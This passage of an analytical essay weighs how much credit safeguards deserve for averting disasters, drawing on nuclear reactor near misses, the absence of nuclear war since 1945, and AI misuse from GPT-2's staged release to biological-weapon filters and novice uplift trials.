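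0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.004

Smaller breaks account for most of the rest. Other reasonable assumptions gave totals from about 2 to 30 in 1,000. These are probabilities of core damage, after which the containment building might still have kept the radioactivity in.

The faults were much more dangerous together than separately. By itself, the damaged lid added about 6 in 10,000 to the estimated risk, the sump about 1 in a million and the pumps about 3 in a million. These figures add up to only a tenth of the estimate for all three faults together. A blocked sump does no harm until the plant needs the sump, and the corroded lid made that need far more likely. The blockage would then have disabled both emergency cooling systems and the containment sprays at once.

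The analysis also estimates the risk from the earlier decision to let the plant keep running. With cracked nozzles in the lid as the only known problem, six more weeks of operation added a risk of about 6 in a million. The later estimate is a thousand times higher. The longer period accounts for a factor of about nine, and the faults left out of the first figure account for the rest. The decision looks tolerable if judged ex ante on the cracks alone, but the NRC could have known more than it did. In 2000 its resident inspector was shown a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid. The picture is included in the report on the incident by GAO (2004), the auditor of Congress.

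### Which barrier gets the credit

Suppose that outside power fails in the two-barrier example and the generators start. The probability that they averted core damage is only 5%, because the pump would have prevented it 95% of the time without them. The generators are like Collins's first catcher, who has a reliable second catcher behind him.

In 1975, an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems. Operators kept the core cool by remotely opening relief valves and running pumps that normally did other jobs. The NRC puts the conditional probability of core damage at 40%. Because the usual safeguards had failed, the operators' improvised cooling almost certainly averted an accident.

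A barrier that holds in a real precursor has worked under conditions that a test may not reproduce. But one success is weak evidence of how often it would fail, since even a barrier that fails half the time has an even chance of holding. The lining at Davis-Besse held, but nobody should rely on such a lining again. Managers nevertheless often take near misses as reassurance.

To credit a rule, analysts can check whether the kind of precursor it addressed became rarer. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required improvements to emergency feedwater systems. Travers (1998), in *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives*, reports that precursors involving these systems averaged about four a year from 1984 to 1996 and fell to zero in 1997, a statistically significant decline. This narrower decline is better evidence for the rule than a fall in all precursors would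 be.

The rule may not have caused the whole decline. Travers attributes it partly to fewer unexpected demands on the pumps, which gave them fewer chances to fail, and reports only a slight reduction in failures per demand. Owners also had their own reason to avoid unplanned shutdowns, because an idle reactor earns nothing, so some of the improvement would probably have come without the NRC.

### The decline since the 1970s

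The NRC's list of significant precursors has at least 34 events from the 1970s, 12 from the 1980s, 3 from the 1990s and 1 since, at Davis-Besse. The list leaves out Three Mile Island because the core was damaged. More reactors were running in the later decades, so the rate per reactor fell more steeply than the count. Smaller precursors have become rarer too. Earlier annual reports by the NRC counted 149 and 138 precursors in ten-year periods that included 2010 to 2012, while Hunter counts 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total so far.

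There is no overall trend within that last decade, but two events account for about 65% of the total risk, so one more bad event could change that result. Precursors involving failed emergency generators have become more common, with 16 in three years, matching the record. Hunter takes the lack of any rising trend as a sign that the NRC's oversight remains effective. That inference is weak, because the rate would also stay flat if oversight made no difference and the plants stayed the same.

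The long decline is stronger evidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Nuclear Safety Report 2013* (2019), which also criticises the NRC sharply, says that nobody can count the accidents the agency has averted but calls the falling number of near misses "highly suggestive". However, the NRC has an interest in a low count. It had a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year (NRC 1999), and it does the calculations that decide whether it has met that goal.

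Changes in reporting make the totals hard to compare over time. Analysts had about 8,200 reports to search for 1980 and 1981, against 165 for 2024, and since 1988 the programme has excluded routine shutdowns in which no safety equipment failed. Counts of severe events are less affected, because plants would probably have reported them under any of the rules. Changes in the models are a more serious problem. Travers says that better modelling may have reduced the count for 1997, but the NRC decided not to spend the money to recalculate old events with new models. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be due to older models giving higher risk estimates for similar events.

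### The dispute over the first estimate

The nuclear industry objected to precursor-based estimates from the beginning. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, searched 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. From the probability that each event would lead to severe core damage, they estimated that such damage occurred 1.7 to 4.5 times per 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Three Mile Island accounted for about half of this estimate. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, replied that the estimate was thirty times too high.

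INPO rightly objected that the event trees were too general to represent the equipment in particular plants and gave operators too little credit for improvising, as those at Browns Ferry had done. But Minogue (1983) notes in the NRC memorandum *Interim Research Information Letter 136* that INPO also counted operating years up to 1982 while leaving out precursors from 1979 to 1982. Leaving them out lowers the rate however safe the plants are.

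INPO also accounted for the repairs made after Three Mile Island. This makes sense in a forecast, but it gives the wrong baseline for judging what the repairs achieved, because their benefit has already been subtracted from the estimate.

After the reviews, the NRC's contractors lowered their estimate only slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. Minogue argues that the estimate would be roughly consistent with the plants' own risk studies, which averaged 0.3, without the three worst events: Three Mile Island, the Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco. He assumes that engineers had fixed the causes of those events. But dropping the worst events once their causes are fixed will always produce a low estimate, and the next bad event may have a new cause, as Davis-Besse did.

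Applying INPO's correction to every probability from the 1970s, by dividing each by thirty, is a harsh test of the long decline. Seven of the 34 significant precursors would still reach the threshold, five of them only just. Only one event has reached it since 2000, even without a correction. Modelling could therefore explain much of the apparent fall, but probably not all of it.

### Missing paths

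An event tree can include only the paths that somebody thought of. Travers reports that about 15% of the precursors from 1994 to 1996 involved events or conditions that the plants' own risk studies had not specifically included. Three of the five precursors in 1997 involved failure mechanisms missing from those studies. The NRC did not have earthquakes in all its plant models until 2017, or high winds until 2020, and most of the models still had no internal fires or floods in 2024. Analysts assess fires and floods separately and more roughly, although the worst precursor on the list, at Browns Ferry, was a fire.

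A model can also include a path to an accident but give it a badly wrong probability. The 1975 government study put the chance of a blocked sump at 1 in a million, with little explanation, and later models used 1 in 20,000. By 2005 the NRC's analysts thought that even a sump without Davis-Besse's extra debris had a 1% to 10% chance of failing after a large break in the lid. For decades, calculations had therefore understated the sump's chance of failing in such an accident by a factor of hundreds.

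### Checking the estimates against accidents

The accident record provides a check that doesn't depend on event trees. American reactors accumulated roughly 430 reactor-years of operation from 1969 to 1979 and had one severe accident. This gives a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, close to the first precursor estimate, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 13.

From 1980 to 2024 they ran for about 4,500 more reactor-years without another. The table shows how likely that would have been if each estimate had applied throughout.

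| Estimate | Severe core damage per 10,000 reactor-years | Chance of no accident in 4,500 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| First precursor estimate, 1969–1979 | 17–45 | Below 0.1% |
| INPO's correction | 0.6–1.5 | 51–77% |
| Average of plant risk studies published by early 1983 | 3 | 26% |
| Preliminary precursor estimate, 1980–1981 | 2.5 | 32% |
| Average of plants' own examinations, 1990s | 0.6 | 76% |
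| Precursor index, 1992–1997 | 0.13 | 94% |

The precursor index adds up each year's conditional probabilities and divides the sum by the number of reactor-years. Travers warns that it can count the same possible accident twice, once when the first barrier fails and again when the second does. The index also leaves out some paths to core damage, so it is better for following trends than for measuring total risk.

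The accident-free years show that the first estimate is too high for the period since 1980. Either the risk fell or the estimate was wrong from the start. Three Mile Island is some evidence that the risk fell. If INPO's figures had applied in the 1970s, the chance of at least one severe accident in that decade's 430 reactor-years would have been only about 2% to 6%.

The accident record is much less useful for choosing among the lower estimates. The lowest figure in the table is less than a twentieth of the plant studies' 3 per 10,000, but forty-five years without an accident favour the lower figure by less than four to one.

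Worldwide data include more accidents, but the accident rate depends on how they are counted. Reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the best-known accidents damaged five cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one damaged core per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 6,700 if Fukushima counts once. The first figure is the right one for estimating the chance that a given reactor's core will be damaged, but the three Fukushima cores are not independent evidence about that chance, because the same tsunami disabled the cooling of all three.

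## Nuclear war since 1945

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. This outcome is the hardest to explain because the methods that helped with other threats are not available. Researchers cannot compare our world with one that had the same weapons but different policies. They also have no trusted model of how often a frightened government would launch its missiles, whereas chemists can calculate what chlorine does to ozone and reactor analysts know how often a generator fails to start.

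### Who claims the credit

The best-known explanation for the absence of nuclear war is deterrence, the idea that governments held back because they feared retaliation. Supporters of arms control credit the treaties that limited weapons and let each side check on the other. Some scholars think leaders came to regard nuclear weapons as taboo and stopped seriously considering their use. Others credit a few individuals who stayed calm at critical moments. The remaining explanation is luck, meaning that war was a real possibility and chance prevented it.

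History helps a little in choosing between these explanations. Fear of retaliation does not easily explain why the United States used no nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, since neither North Korea nor North Vietnam had any. A taboo would explain it, but so would fear of the Soviet Union or a lack of suitable targets. Arms control came too late to explain the early decades, because the first treaty restricting nuclear tests was signed in 1963 and the first limits on the superpowers' missiles were agreed in 1972. Both followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba to force the Soviet Union to remove its nuclear missiles. Treaties may have lowered the risk later, but governments tend to sign them when relations have already improved.

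How much credit deterrence deserves depends on the baseline. It may have prevented the use of nuclear weapons, compared with a world in which only one side had them. Nuclear war would have been impossible in a world without nuclear weapons, so measured against that baseline, deterrence could only have helped by preventing conventional wars. Y2K repairs occasionally caused failures, but nuclear deterrence requires the weapons that make the disaster possible.

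### What 77 quiet years rule out

Suppose that every year carries the same chance of nuclear war, x, whatever happened the year before. The chance of n quiet years in a row is then (1 − x)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of x at which a record this quiet would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05, so x ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly by testing its first atomic bomb in 1949, 77 years ago. The upper bound is therefore 3/77, or about 3.9% a year. The table shows how little this bound excludes.

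| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 quiet years | Chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 3.9% | 5% | 98% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is only about twice as likely if the yearly risk is 0.01% as it is if the risk is 1%. Yet at the lower risk the next century would almost certainly pass without a nuclear war, while at the higher risk there would probably be one.

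Even this weak bound assumes that the risk is constant. If nearly all the danger came in a few crises, n should be the number of crises, because the quiet years between them are not evidence. Five crises without a war are consistent, at the same 95% level, with a risk of up to 45% in each. The bound also applies only to the world as it was, with deterrence, treaties and cautious officers all in place, so it can't be used to estimate how much higher the risk would have been if any one of them had been missing.

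### Whether the long peace is a real change

Ordinary wars are common enough to count, so some researchers have studied them for signs that the world became safer. Large wars between countries have been rarer since the Second World War, a period many historians call the "long peace". Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, asked whether chance could explain the difference.

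The test uses Lewis Fry Richardson's model, in which new wars begin at a constant average rate and their sizes follow a power law: the probability that a war kills x people is proportional to x^(−α). Most wars are small and a very few are enormous. For the larger wars since 1823, α is about 1.5, which is so low that the average size doesn't converge as more wars are counted, because one new war can outweigh all the earlier ones. Long runs of small wars are therefore normal even if the rate of new wars and the distribution of their sizes haven't changed.

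*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) covers 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 and defines a "large" war as one in the top quarter by battle deaths, with at least 26,625. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Clauset then simulated alternative histories by keeping the years in which wars began and drawing each war's size at random from the whole record. In 62% of these histories, at least one stretch of 64 years or more had no more than five large wars. The long peace would therefore be unremarkable even if the underlying risk of large wars had not changed.

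The 62% figure makes the long peace look more ordinary than it was, because it covers a peaceful stretch anywhere in 181 years, and people had a reason to look at the years after the Second World War in particular. At the average rate for the whole period, 64 years should contain between eight and nine large wars. A simple calculation gives about a 15% probability of five or fewer in a period chosen in advance, which is still too high to rule out chance.

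Clauset estimates that if large wars continue at the post-war rate, the pattern will not become statistically significant until about 100 years after 2003. With no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less. In Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Clauset gives a range of 100 to 140 years and adds that a model that included who fought, where and why might need less time.

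Clauset infers that any change since 1945 cannot have been dramatic. But an important change could easily have gone undetected in the data. Suppose large wars had become half as common after 1940. By the same simple calculation, the decline would have reached the usual level of statistical significance only if there had been three or fewer large wars in 64 years, and the chance of that was only about 40%.

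Later studies have found changes by testing for something slightly different, a shift in the distribution of war sizes at some date. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, used an algorithm to estimate how many such shifts occurred and when, without assuming a power law. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others around the 1830s and 1994. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) repeats an earlier estimate of 1950, the year the Korean War began, and tries to make it more precise using the frequency of certain words in books. This works only if the word frequencies and the wars changed at the same time, which the paper describes as a strong assumption.

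The disagreement is partly about whether to divide battle deaths by world population. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has declined, prefers to divide because the result approximates an average person's chance of dying in a war. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, and that the method implies a larger population in Canada should make a war in Yemen bloodier. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds that wars have not become more severe despite strong population growth. Believers in the long peace can interpret this finding as progress, while sceptics can interpret it as no change.

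The dispute over whether wars became smaller around 1950 matters less for nuclear war than it seems. Even if they did, nuclear weapons are only one possible cause. The United Nations was also new, and Fagan and colleagues cite one writer, Goldstein, who gives it much of the credit. Fewer ordinary wars also would not show that the world was safer overall, because deterrence might have prevented several medium-sized wars each century while adding a small chance of one far worse than any in the data.

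### Counting attacks that never came

Political scientists have tried to measure deterrence more directly by listing crises and checking how often threats worked. In *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, Huth and Russett (1984) studied 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which a state threatened to defend another that seemed about to be attacked. Success was associated with close economic and political ties between the defender and the state it protected, and with a local military advantage, but not with a formal alliance.

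A later version of Huth and Russett's list had 58 crises, of which they counted 34 (59%) as successes. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same cases and accepted only ten as genuine attempts at deterrence, with at most two successes. Fearon (2002) notes in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that the only success Lebow and Stein considered solid was an American threat that stopped Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964. Huth and Russett replied that even this case did not qualify, because the United States had threatened to cut off aid rather than to fight.

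Both teams agreed that deterrence succeeds when a state considering an attack decides against it because of the defender's threat. They disagreed about how to tell that a state was considering an attack. Huth and Russett looked at behaviour, such as troop movements and official statements. Lebow and Stein answered that governments move troops for many reasons, and they wanted documents or other historical evidence that the attacker seriously meant to attack and the defender meant to fight. Huth and Russett objected that Lebow and Stein had no fixed rules for judging intentions, so knowing how a crisis ended could have influenced how they classified it.

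Going by behaviour overstates how often threats prevent attacks, and requiring proof of intent understates it. Suppose that in 100 crises, 60 governments mean to attack and 40 are bluffing. Threats stop 30 of the 60, so the true success rate is 50%. A researcher who goes by behaviour also counts the 40 bluffs as successes and reports 70%. Another researcher counts only cases with proof that the government meant to attack. Attacks that went ahead produce orders, plans and memoirs, so proof might survive for 10 of those 30. A government that decided against attacking has little reason to record that it had meant to, so proof might survive for only two of the 30 that threats stopped. This researcher finds two successes in 12 cases, a rate of 17%.

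Fearon identifies a further problem that better archives would not solve. A crisis enters the list only after a government has made a threat, so the list leaves out every government that expected resistance and made no threat. Those that expected resistance and went ahead anyway were the most determined. Austria-Hungary fully expected Serbia to fight in 1914, so Serbia's mobilisation was entirely believable and changed nothing. Germany, by contrast, had not expected the United States to step in during a 1903 dispute over Venezuelan debts. It backed down when the American navy gathered in the Caribbean, although it was doubtful that President Theodore Roosevelt would go to war.

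Threats made during a crisis therefore tend to fail where they are most credible. By requiring that threats be credible, Lebow and Stein selected the cases in which deterrence was least likely to work. The same reasoning helps explain why alliances were not correlated with successful deterrence. A strong alliance discourages most challengers in advance, so only the stubborn ones go on to start a crisis.

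Reclassifying the cases has not ended the argument. *Practicing Coercion*, a later reanalysis, finds that Lebow and Stein's own data support deterrence theory better than the data the theory's supporters collected, and suggests that historical records alone are unlikely to settle the matter. Even if researchers agreed on a success rate, they would learn little from it about nuclear war, because the main claim for nuclear deterrence is that it kept governments from starting such crises at all, and no list includes crises that never began.

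### The submarine and the satellite

Near misses are the closest thing to precursors in this field, and two of them have become famous. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were pursuing a Soviet submarine, B-59, and dropping practice depth charges to signal it to surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, talked him out of it.

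Witnesses disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing the torpedo. The best-known account is from Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio interception team on board, and appears in the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov remembered Savitsky shouting, while the submarine was under water, that they would sink the Americans and die doing it. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and surfaced. According to Peace News, two other officers on board also recalled an order, given while the submarine was submerged, to prepare the torpedo.

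The National Security Archive (2022), which collects declassified documents in Washington, places the most dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced. It relies partly on Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine and was not there. In Ketov's version, searchlights and gunfire from low-flying aircraft convinced Savitsky that war had begun. He ordered the crew to dive urgently and prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer was blocking the ladder. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the torpedo officer.

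Arkhipov's only known public statement, from 1997, does not settle the question. He described the aircraft and said that a captain in that position could have dived and treated the situation as war, but he mentioned neither his own role nor an order to fire. He was angry that the story had come out and regarded it as an attempt to disgrace the navy, so he had a reason to play the incident down. The commanders had left it out of their official report and kept it quiet for decades. The other accounts are recollections published more than thirty years later.

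The second incident took place on September 26, 1983, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites when the computer reported an American missile launch, and then four more. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov doubted the warning mainly because he expected a real American attack to involve a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar later showed nothing. Petrov reported a false alarm and, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, became known as "the man who saved the world from nuclear war".

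Hardly anybody disputes what Petrov did, but there is good reason to doubt that he prevented a war. The computer automatically sent its alarm up the chain of command, which had at least three levels above his centre. Soviet forces were also organised to absorb an attack and then retaliate. The leadership could have raised its forces' readiness on a satellite warning alone, but it would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. If so, Petrov was like Collins's first catcher, with several others behind him.

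It is uncertain how reliable the other safeguards were. Everyone above Petrov would have been looking at the same satellite data, so one error could have misled them all. Ground radar was a more useful backup because it did not depend on the satellites. A doctrine describes what leaders plan to do, but they might act differently in a panic. Petrov deserves full credit ex ante because he did not know whether anyone above him would catch the mistake, even though the chance that he averted a war is probably small.

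### Whether near misses show danger or safety

Some people read a list of near misses as proof that nuclear war is likely, while others point out that they all ended safely.

A rough calculation can show how the two readings fit together, even if the failure rates are unknown. The yearly risk is the number of near misses per year multiplied by the chance that a near miss ends in war. Suppose someone starts by treating every value of that chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k near misses without a war, their best estimate of the chance that the next one ends in war is 1/(k + 2), a standard result in probability.

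| Near misses in 77 years | Near misses per year | Chance that the next one ends in war | Yearly risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.065 | 14% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 1.3 | 1.0% | 1.3% |

Learning of the first few near misses should raise the estimate of the risk considerably. After that, each new discovery makes near misses look more frequent but each one less dangerous, and the two effects almost cancel. The calculation treats all near misses as alike, but false alarms are common, and counting them all produces a long list of events that were never close to war.

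People who judge near misses one at a time tend to overlook what their estimates imply together. *Nuclear war anthropics*, an online discussion, quotes a participant who gave many of the near misses about a 25% chance each of leading to nuclear war, then doubted those estimates because they "add up". Ten independent near misses with that chance would all end safely only 6% of the time. It is easier to believe that most of the estimates were too high than that the world was very lucky.

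### Looking back from a world that survived

People give another reason for distrusting a record without nuclear war. If a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would be counting the years since, so people could only ever find a record without extinction.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this leads people to underestimate the worst risks. ("Anthropic" here means connected with the existence of observers.) In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have an eruption, and people survive in 50 of these. That leaves 550 inhabited worlds, of which only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. In general, if P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving it, the true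 chance exceeds the share that survivors see by a factor of

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history should give us no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They wrote mainly about natural disasters, but their argument could also apply to nuclear war.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence. In his example, Jack lives on Earth and Jill lives on Mars, where there are no volcanoes. Jill would have been alive to see Earth destroyed, so nobody doubts that she can learn from its survival that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same history of Earth. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack, which has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should draw the same conclusion.

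Extending the volcano example shows where the original argument goes wrong. Suppose people look back on eleven periods and find one eruption, a rate of 9%. They want to know whether they live in a dangerous world, where the true chance of an eruption is 50% per period, or a safer one, where it is 9%. The chance of surviving an eruption is 10% in both worlds.

| | Dangerous worlds | Safer worlds |
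|---|---|---|
| Number at the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Still inhabited after eleven periods | 139 | 39,100 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 54 | 3,860 |

Among inhabited worlds, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as common in the dangerous group (39%) as in the safer group (10%). Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors of a dangerous world see a misleadingly calm past. But hardly any dangerous worlds have survivors, and once that is included, the record favours the safer world by about 70 to one. Thomas calls leaving this out base-rate neglect, the error of ignoring how common something was to begin with.

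Thomas's argument assumes that people should match their expectations to the known chances even when an event affects how many people will ever live. Some philosophers reject this principle, and it conflicts with some theories of how to reason from one's own existence. Thomas expects it to be controversial. But rejecting it would make ordinary reasoning about a coin toss depend, oddly, on whether the toss could affect the size of the future population.

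If Thomas is right, the 3/n bound needs no correction. He applies much the same rule to a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy every planet nearby. No such collapse has reached Earth's part of the universe in 13.7 billion years, so they should happen there no more than about once in 4.5 billion years on average. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, the correction for nuclear war depends on whether anyone would be left to look back. It would be large for a war that nearly always caused extinction. But their formula gives a correction factor of only 1.06 if there were a 90% chance of survivors able to study the past, even for a war that had a 50% chance of happening.

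The shortness of the nuclear record is therefore a bigger problem than selection. Dynomight, in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, argues that 62 uneventful years should modestly lower the estimated risk, and compares the situation to juggling chainsaws while climbing without a rope. A few months without an accident are some evidence that this is safe, but much weaker than the reasons for thinking it dangerous. Someone who considered yearly risks of 0.1%, 1% and 3% equally likely in 1949 should by now have lowered their average estimate from 1.4% to about 0.6%, which would still make a nuclear war in the next hundred years a serious possibility.

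## AI misuse: GPT-2 in 2019 and biological safeguards since 2025

The evidence on whether safeguards prevented a catastrophe should be better for AI than for nuclear war, because developers can run the same model with and without its safeguards, while nobody can rerun the Cold War without deterrence. Competitors also release similar models with fewer restrictions, which gives researchers something close to a control group. For GPT-2, a model that caused alarm in 2019, the evidence is good enough to reach a conclusion.

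### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many groups could initially release a similar model, and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

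OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages: a version 8% of the full size in February, one about a quarter of the size in May, one half the size in August, and the full model in November. In August, before the full release, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling released their own version of the full model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, valued the computing at about $50,000. They built the copy because OpenAI had withheld the original. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large.

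When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although the model could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. In a Cornell survey, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples.

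Machine-written spam can go unnoticed, whereas in the earlier cases everyone could see that the disaster had not happened. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and that 100 posts in every 100,000 came from GPT-2. The detector would flag 95 of those and 4,995 human-written posts, so about 98% of the posts it flagged would be false positives. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Its report is therefore good evidence that fake text was not widespread, but weak evidence that there were no small amounts of it.

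The most likely explanation for the missing flood is that GPT-2 was not good enough to be worth misusing. It needed several tries to produce a good sample, and spammers already had templates and cheap writers. The half-size model, which anyone could download from August, was nearly as convincing as the full one. Readers in another Cornell survey gave it a credibility score of 6.72 out of 10, compared with 6.91 for the full model. If spammers had been waiting for a better model, the flood should have begun with the half-size model or the Brown replica.

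The delay in releasing GPT-2 therefore deserves very little credit for averting harm. It protected nobody from late August, when a replica was freely available. It may have prevented some misuse in the six months before that, but this is unlikely because little misuse was reported in the autumn, when anyone could use the replica. The wider threat of misuse was only postponed. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reports disrupting influence operations, scams and fraud, among other misuse, between December 2025 and August 2026.

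OpenAI's defenders also credit the delay in releasing GPT-2 with setting a precedent for more dangerous models. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, made this argument in MIT Technology Review, while Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that GPT-2 had warranted the fanfare. Both can be right. The precedent had some effect within months, as Hugging Face and the Allen Institute itself adopted staged releases. Releasing a model in stages also lets people look for signs of trouble before they take the next step, an advantage that Neustadt and Fineberg saw in stockpiling the swine flu vaccine.

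### Safeguards against help with biological weapons

Fake news and spam do their damage gradually, so a company can release a model, watch for misuse and correct its mistakes. A single biological attack could kill a great many people, so developers have tried to act before they see any misuse.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), including filters aimed narrowly at requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the step as precautionary. It had not shown that Opus 4 could help people with basic scientific training build such weapons, but it could no longer confidently rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, also without definite proof that the model was dangerous enough to need it.

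Anthropic has since become more definite. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning help the person could not find elsewhere. The company launched Fable 5 with filters that sent almost all biology queries to a less capable model. In August 2026 it narrowed the filters, which cut these redirections by about 85%, but Fable 5 still could not be used for professional biology or drug development.

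By September, Anthropic was treating several of its models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and had moved on to assessing whether the models could replace or greatly speed up experts. In its August 2026 risk report, it rated the overall risk from such weapons as low, as Benzinga (2026) reported. These judgements are compatible because the capability assessment is about what a model could do without safeguards. The low rating is for the risk with safeguards in place, so it depends on how well they work.

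### Testing the threat without a catastrophe

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers give one group of novices access to AI models and the internet, give a second group only the internet, and compare the results. They can switch off the models' filters for the trial so that it measures the threat without safeguards.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 novices without protocols or teachers attempted five tasks that together modelled a difficult workflow, using harmless materials. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed them, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

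So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, even though the result looks clearly negative. Its designers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They later calculated that the trial would have had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success. A null result was therefore 27% likely if AI tripled the odds and about 95% likely if AI made no difference. The result favours "no difference" over a tripling by about 3.5 to one, but over a doubling by only 1.5 to one.

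Other results from the same trial suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. A statistical model that they fitted after the trial, combining all the tasks, estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

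On computer-based tasks, the same generation of models made a much larger difference. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight tests of biological knowledge and reasoning. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Only some participants were randomly assigned, and they knew which group they were in, but neither flaw is likely to explain a fourfold difference.

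| Trial | Models tested | Participants | Task | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, filters off | 153 | Laboratory work | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | 57 | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (2.63 to 6.87) |
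| Gupta and colleagues | Unnamed model before release, published in 2026 | 139 in biology | Written plans | No material uplift in biology |
| Reflection AI | Beam and Kimi K3, both open-weight, 2026 | 20 | Written plans | Mean scores 0.4 and 6.6, both medians zero; no group without AI |

Writing a plan falls somewhere between answering questions and doing laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which experts graded plans without knowing who had used AI. The study had 527 participants and covered four kinds of weapon. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who planned with AI from the start and for people who used it to revise an existing plan. Only the radiological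 plans met this standard. Amazon changed the model's training and filters, and in a repeat test the improvement no longer met the standard.

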